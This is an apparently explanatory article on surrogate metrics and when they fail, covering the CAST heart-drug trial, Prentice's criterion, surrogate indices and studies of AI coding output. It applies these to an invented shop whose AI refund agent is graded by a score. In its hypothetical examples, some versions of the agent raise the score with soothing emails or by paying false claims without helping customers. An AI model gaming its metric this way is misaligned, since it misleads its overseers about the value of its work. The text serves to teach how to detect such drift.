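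The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), a difference of about four standard errors (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that doctors should not use either drug in patients with few or no symptoms, even though both may suppress the extra beats.

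The heartbeat counts were right, so counting more accurately would not have revealed the problem. The result also did not show whether every drug would fail, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the trial continued as CAST-II with a third drug, moricizine. A surrogate can work for one treatment and fail for another, so evidence that the shop's score tracked returning customers under one version of the agent may not apply to a version that raises the score in a different way.

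### Prentice's criterion, and why correlation is not enough

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. A measure is a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Leaving aside the details of survival times, the main conditions are

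P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S) and P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).

The first condition means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome. The second means that the surrogate helps predict the outcome. Prentice also required that any effect of the treatment on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

Many people check only the second condition, which amounts to a correlation. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets warned against this in 1996. The shop's first scoring rule, which rewarded tickets that stayed quiet for seven days, shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the customers are patient and half are not, and 90% of tickets from patient customers score 1, compared with 60% of tickets from impatient ones. The overall score is 75%. Within six months, 60% of patient customers and 30% of impatient ones also order again, however their tickets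 ended.

Among customers whose tickets scored 1, 48% return, compared with 36% of those whose tickets scored 0. The score predicts returns but doesn't affect them. If a new version writes such soothing emails that impatient customers also stay quiet 90% of the time, the score rises to 90%. Based on the old return rates, the share of customers who return should then rise from 45% to 46.8%, but it stays at 45%. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this kind of overestimate, which arises when something unobserved affects both the early measure and the later outcome.

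The outcome can also get worse. If the emails irritate impatient customers, so that only 25% of them return, the overall share falls to 42.5% while the score rises. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

Checking Prentice's first condition would expose the problem, but only after six months. Among customers whose tickets scored 1, 48% of those served by the old version return, compared with 45% of those served by the new version, even if the emails irritate nobody. With 5,000 such tickets from each version, that three-point gap is three standard errors. The owner should make this comparison after every large change.

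Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample may not reveal a gap that exists. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that even a measure that meets Prentice's criteria may have no causal link to the outcome, because comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value differs from controlling that value in an experiment. Few measures could meet the criteria exactly, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

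### The surrogate index

If one early measure misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may miss less. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the *surrogate index* on this idea. An analyst uses past data to predict the late outcome from a set of early measures S and facts X known before the treatment, such as a customer's earlier orders:

μ(s, x) = average Y among past customers with S = s and X = x.

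She then runs a short experiment, calculates μ for each customer in it, and compares the two groups' averages. The difference estimates the treatment's effect on an outcome that nobody has seen yet.

In the invented shop example, the outcome could be a customer's spending over the next year, predicted from whether she complains again and whether she orders again within 30 days. This prediction uses no facts known in advance.

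| First 30 days | Next year's spending, from past customers | Share under version A | Share under version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, orders again | $100 | 20% | 16% |
| Quiet, no order | $40 | 60% | 74% |
| Complains again, orders again | $70 | 5% | 2% |
| Complains again, no order | $10 | 15% | 8% |
| Surrogate index | | $49.00 | $47.80 |

With version B, 90% of customers stay quiet, compared with 80% with version A, so B scores ten points higher under a rule that rewards quiet tickets. A scores slightly higher on the index because more of its customers order again.

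*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. *Unconfoundedness* requires that the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment, after accounting for what the analyst knows in advance. It fails if B receives the easier tickets, and random assignment ensures it. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's first condition applied to the whole set of early measures. It fails if B pays so many false claims that dishonest customers return for more in the autumn, since nothing in the first 30 days reflects that. *Comparability* requires that the early measures predict spending in the experiment just as they did in the past. This assumption is doubtful if staff handled the tickets in the past data, since a customer's silence may have meant something different then. A correlation measured under a reference policy has the same weakness.

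Random assignment can secure only the first assumption. The other two concern months that have not happened yet, so the best check is to wait and compare the estimates with the actual outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with revenue over 18 months. It reports that after the first month, the index gave estimates of the treatment effect indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to treat by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

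Practitioners are less convinced that an index is worth the effort. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts broadly agreed that the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the outcome itself, is often hard to beat. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They also distrusted indices too complicated to explain, and expected indices learned from ordinary records to be biased. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often misjudged the long-term effect of advertising, sometimes even its sign. The confidence intervals around an index can also be too narrow, because they leave out the risk that its assumptions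 are false.

The experts thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The exceptions tend to involve pricing and the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, it lost 0.5% of viewing time after three weeks but gained viewing time by the third month. A refund agent affects both what customers end up paying and the quality of the service, so the Netflix figure is less reassuring for its owner.

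### Testing a metric on past changes

An owner who has made several changes to her agent can check whether the changes that raised the score most also improved the outcome most. She needs an experiment for each change that measured its effect on both. In the table, the metric is the score and the outcome is the share of customers who order again within six months, both in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on the metric | Effect on the outcome | Straight-line prediction |
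|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.50 |

The best straight line through these points is

outcome effect = 0.55 + 0.19 × metric effect.

The slope is positive and the correlation is 0.76, so the metric would look sound in a report that gave only these two numbers. But the outcome effect rises by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 from one change to the next and then falls by 0.3. A fitted curve with a squared term peaks at a metric effect of about 3.7. For a sixth change that raised the score by 6 points, the line predicts a gain of 1.7 points in returning customers and the curve predicts 0.7. The line's single slope averages over the range where raising the score further increases this gain and the range where it reduces it. The owner's next change will be in the second range.

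The turn depends on the last point, though. If each outcome effect has a standard error of 0.2 points, the fall from 1.5 to 1.2 is only about one standard error of the difference between them. If 40% of customers usually return, even a standard error of 0.2 requires about 120,000 tickets in each of the two groups, or 12 weeks of the shop's entire business. The owner should therefore rerun change 5 before going further.

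Noise can also create a slope where no effect exists. Sigerson and colleagues suggest imagining fake experiments that randomly split customers into two groups and treat both the same. By chance, one group gets more of the patient customers, so it has a higher score and more returns. With the patient and impatient customers described earlier, many such experiments would show a slope of about 0.12, the gap between 48% and 36%, even though the score has no effect.

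Larger experiments reduce this bias. Sigerson and colleagues also describe splitting each experiment's customers at random, then measuring the effect on the metric in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, so that chance differences in the two halves are unrelated. Random error in the metric effects will still flatten the slope, so splitting works best when the experiments are also large. Instead of estimating the slope, the owner could check which decision rule would have led to the best outcomes in her past experiments.

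The past experiments may be a poor guide. Teams usually stop a clearly harmful change early, so few of the long experiments in their records involve harm. The next change may also work through a different mechanism from the ones already tested. One expert gave the example of a company that finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then sends users a notification every seventh day. The notifications raise activity at 7 days, but that activity no longer predicts activity at 60.

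### From writing code to software that people use

AI-assisted programming is the best-studied case of a chain that runs from activity to value, because researchers have measured several of its links.

The first link is the time a task takes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased the time by 19%. The tools date from early 2025, so the finding about AI is out of date, but the gap between estimated and measured time is still a reason to be cautious about using people's own estimates as a metric.

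In the follow-up, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. AI appeared to change task times by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable because the tasks and people in the trial had changed, although its method had stayed much the same. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than the estimates suggest.

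The next link is finished changes to the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Among the 564 with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month between early 2025 and April 2026. That is 2.09 times the baseline, but it includes trends that affected the whole company. Comparing each developer before and after they started using AI, and adjusting for those trends, gave an estimate of 1.46 times, though other methods gave smaller effects.

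The study found little sign that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A pull request merged in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of careful human review than one merged in 2024, although the company counts them equally. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

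Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the chain furthest, with data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised *commits* (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The gains shrank most along the chain for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

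They also counted new apps in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the fall-off with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by

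G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The two constants in this formula were chosen to fit the data for autocomplete, the earliest type of tool, which raised lines of code by 228%. Applied repeatedly, the formula gives gains of about 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%). In this model, even an unlimited supply of code can't raise the next stage's output by more than 59% unless people at that stage also get more done.

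The fit is good, but other explanations could contribute to the same pattern.

- AI tools may write longer code for the same function, which inflates the count of lines.
- A release with twice as many new features still counts as one release.
- Finding users takes time, and the data cover barely a year of apps written with agents.
- People's attention is limited, so good new apps may divide the same audience among them.
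- The extra apps may simply be worse.
- Software that companies write for their own use never appears in an app store.

| Study | Link it measures | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | AI use to time per task | 19% longer | Later tools, less experienced developers |
| METR's follow-up | The same, with later tools | 18% and 4% shorter, both uncertain | Tasks and developers that stayed out of the trial |
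| He and colleagues | AI use to pull requests | 2.09 times the baseline; 1.46 times within developers | Whether the added code is worth having |
| Demirer and colleagues | AI use to commits, releases and app use | +180%, +30%, no rise in use | Quality, company software, slow adoption |

These results come from different people and periods, so multiplying them would not give the effect of AI on the value of software. They also don't settle how much value AI adds. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that the highest answers are too high. Kwa (2026) examined a report that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argues that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided each line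 is as good as before, but had not increased research eightfold. Others at METR disagree. Still, a manager who counted only commits would have overstated the growth in releases by a factor of six.

### A monitoring rule for the refund agent

The shop's owner can't wait for a yearly study of her own chain, so she needs a rule for noticing within weeks that the score no longer matches what happens to customers. Each week, staff audit 200 random tickets from the week before, so the bank has had time to confirm payments. Without seeing the score, they decide whether the shop settled each ticket correctly.

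Suppose the score and the staff verdict have usually agreed on 90% of tickets. The standard error of a weekly figure is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points,

and three standard errors below 90% is 83.6%. The owner sets the alarm near 84%, and acts if the two agree on 167 tickets or fewer. Factories have long used limits of three standard errors to monitor production, because they rarely cause false alarms.

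| True agreement | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | about six years |
| 88% | 4% | about half a year |
| 85% | 30% | about three weeks |
| 80% | 91% | about one week |

The rule catches a sudden break quickly but is slow to catch a small decline. A second alarm, on the average of the last eight weeks, helps catch small declines. With 1,600 tickets, the standard error is 0.75 points, so the second alarm's limit is just under 88%.

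Total agreement can also stay the same while the errors change direction. Suppose that out of 200 tickets, staff usually reject 10 that scored 1 and accept 10 that scored 0. The errors cancel, and the average score is right. If staff later reject 20 that scored 1 and accept none that scored 0, agreement is still 90%, but the average score is ten points too high. The owner should separately count tickets that scored 1 but were rejected. With a usual count of 10, the same three-standard-error rule sets the alarm for this count at 20.

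### Outcomes that take months

Staff can judge whether the shop paid the right amount, but not whether the customer will come back. To find out, the owner can follow the customers from each week's tickets and record disputed payments after one month, repeat orders after six months and spending after a year. If in January the score stops predicting yearly spending, the owner won't be able to tell from this record alone until the following January.

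Sigerson and colleagues found no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. The owner could keep a random 5% of customers on the first released version of the agent for a year, while everyone else gets each new version. She should assign versions by customer rather than by ticket, because a customer who deals with both versions can't show the lasting effect of either. Fixes for serious faults have to go to both groups.

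The smaller group will provide 52,000 tickets over the year. If each comes from a different customer, the owner will know the difference in the share who order again to within about 0.4 percentage points. If the newer versions score eight points higher but their customers are no more likely to order again, a year of improving the score has done nothing for that outcome. The experiment compares the first version with all the later changes together, so it can't show which change was at fault. She would have to look for it in her shorter experiments.

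### When the audit changes

Agreement can fall because the auditors have changed, even if the grader and the agent haven't. The auditors may have become stricter, which would show in their verdicts on the old tickets mixed into each audit. They may also have become more lenient. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review.

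Unusually high agreement between the grader and the staff who audit it can be a bad sign. If agreement rises above 96%, three standard errors over the usual level, the grader may have improved, but the staff may instead have begun to approve whatever they see or to use a language model that makes the same mistakes as the grader. The owner should keep the number of audits per person fixed as the business grows and forbid auditors from using the grader's model.

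A change in the mix of tickets can also lower agreement. Suppose the score and the staff agree on 75% of tickets about gifts and 92% of all others. When gifts make up 12% of tickets, overall agreement is 90%. After Christmas they make up half, and agreement falls to 83.5% and sets off the alarm. Calculating agreement separately for each kind of ticket shows that the grader has not got worse at either. It was already weaker on gifts, and that weakness now affects a larger share of tickets.

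### Repair, replace or drop

After an alarm, the owner should stop using the score to choose between versions of the agent until she knows the cause. She may not need to stop the agent, because agreement also falls when a new version does good work that the grader scores too low. In that case, the share of tickets that staff accept will hold steady or rise. If that share falls, the agent needs attention first.

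Repairing the grader is enough when the disagreements share a cause that a better rule can remove. If 25 of 40 disagreements involve partial refunds in euros, the grader probably converts the currency wrongly. The owner can fix the conversion, run the new version on the tickets staff have already audited, and check it on the next week's tickets before trusting it again.

She needs to replace the metric when the grader applies its rule correctly and staff agree with its verdicts, but higher scores no longer bring better outcomes. A turn like the one after change 4 would be enough evidence if a second experiment confirmed it. The replacement should include what the old metric missed, perhaps disputed payments and repeat orders within 30 days. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogates learned from old experiments go out of date, so she should run both metrics side by side for a few months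 and retest the new one whenever she changes the model, the tools or the refund policy.

If no easily collected measure predicts the outcome, or each new one fails soon after the owner starts to optimise for it, she should drop the score as a target and rely on the audits instead. If staff accept about 80% of tickets, four weeks of audits measure the acceptance rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough for a monthly decision about the agent. She can keep the score on her dashboard to detect faults, since a sudden fall from 90% to 60% would still probably mean that something had broken.
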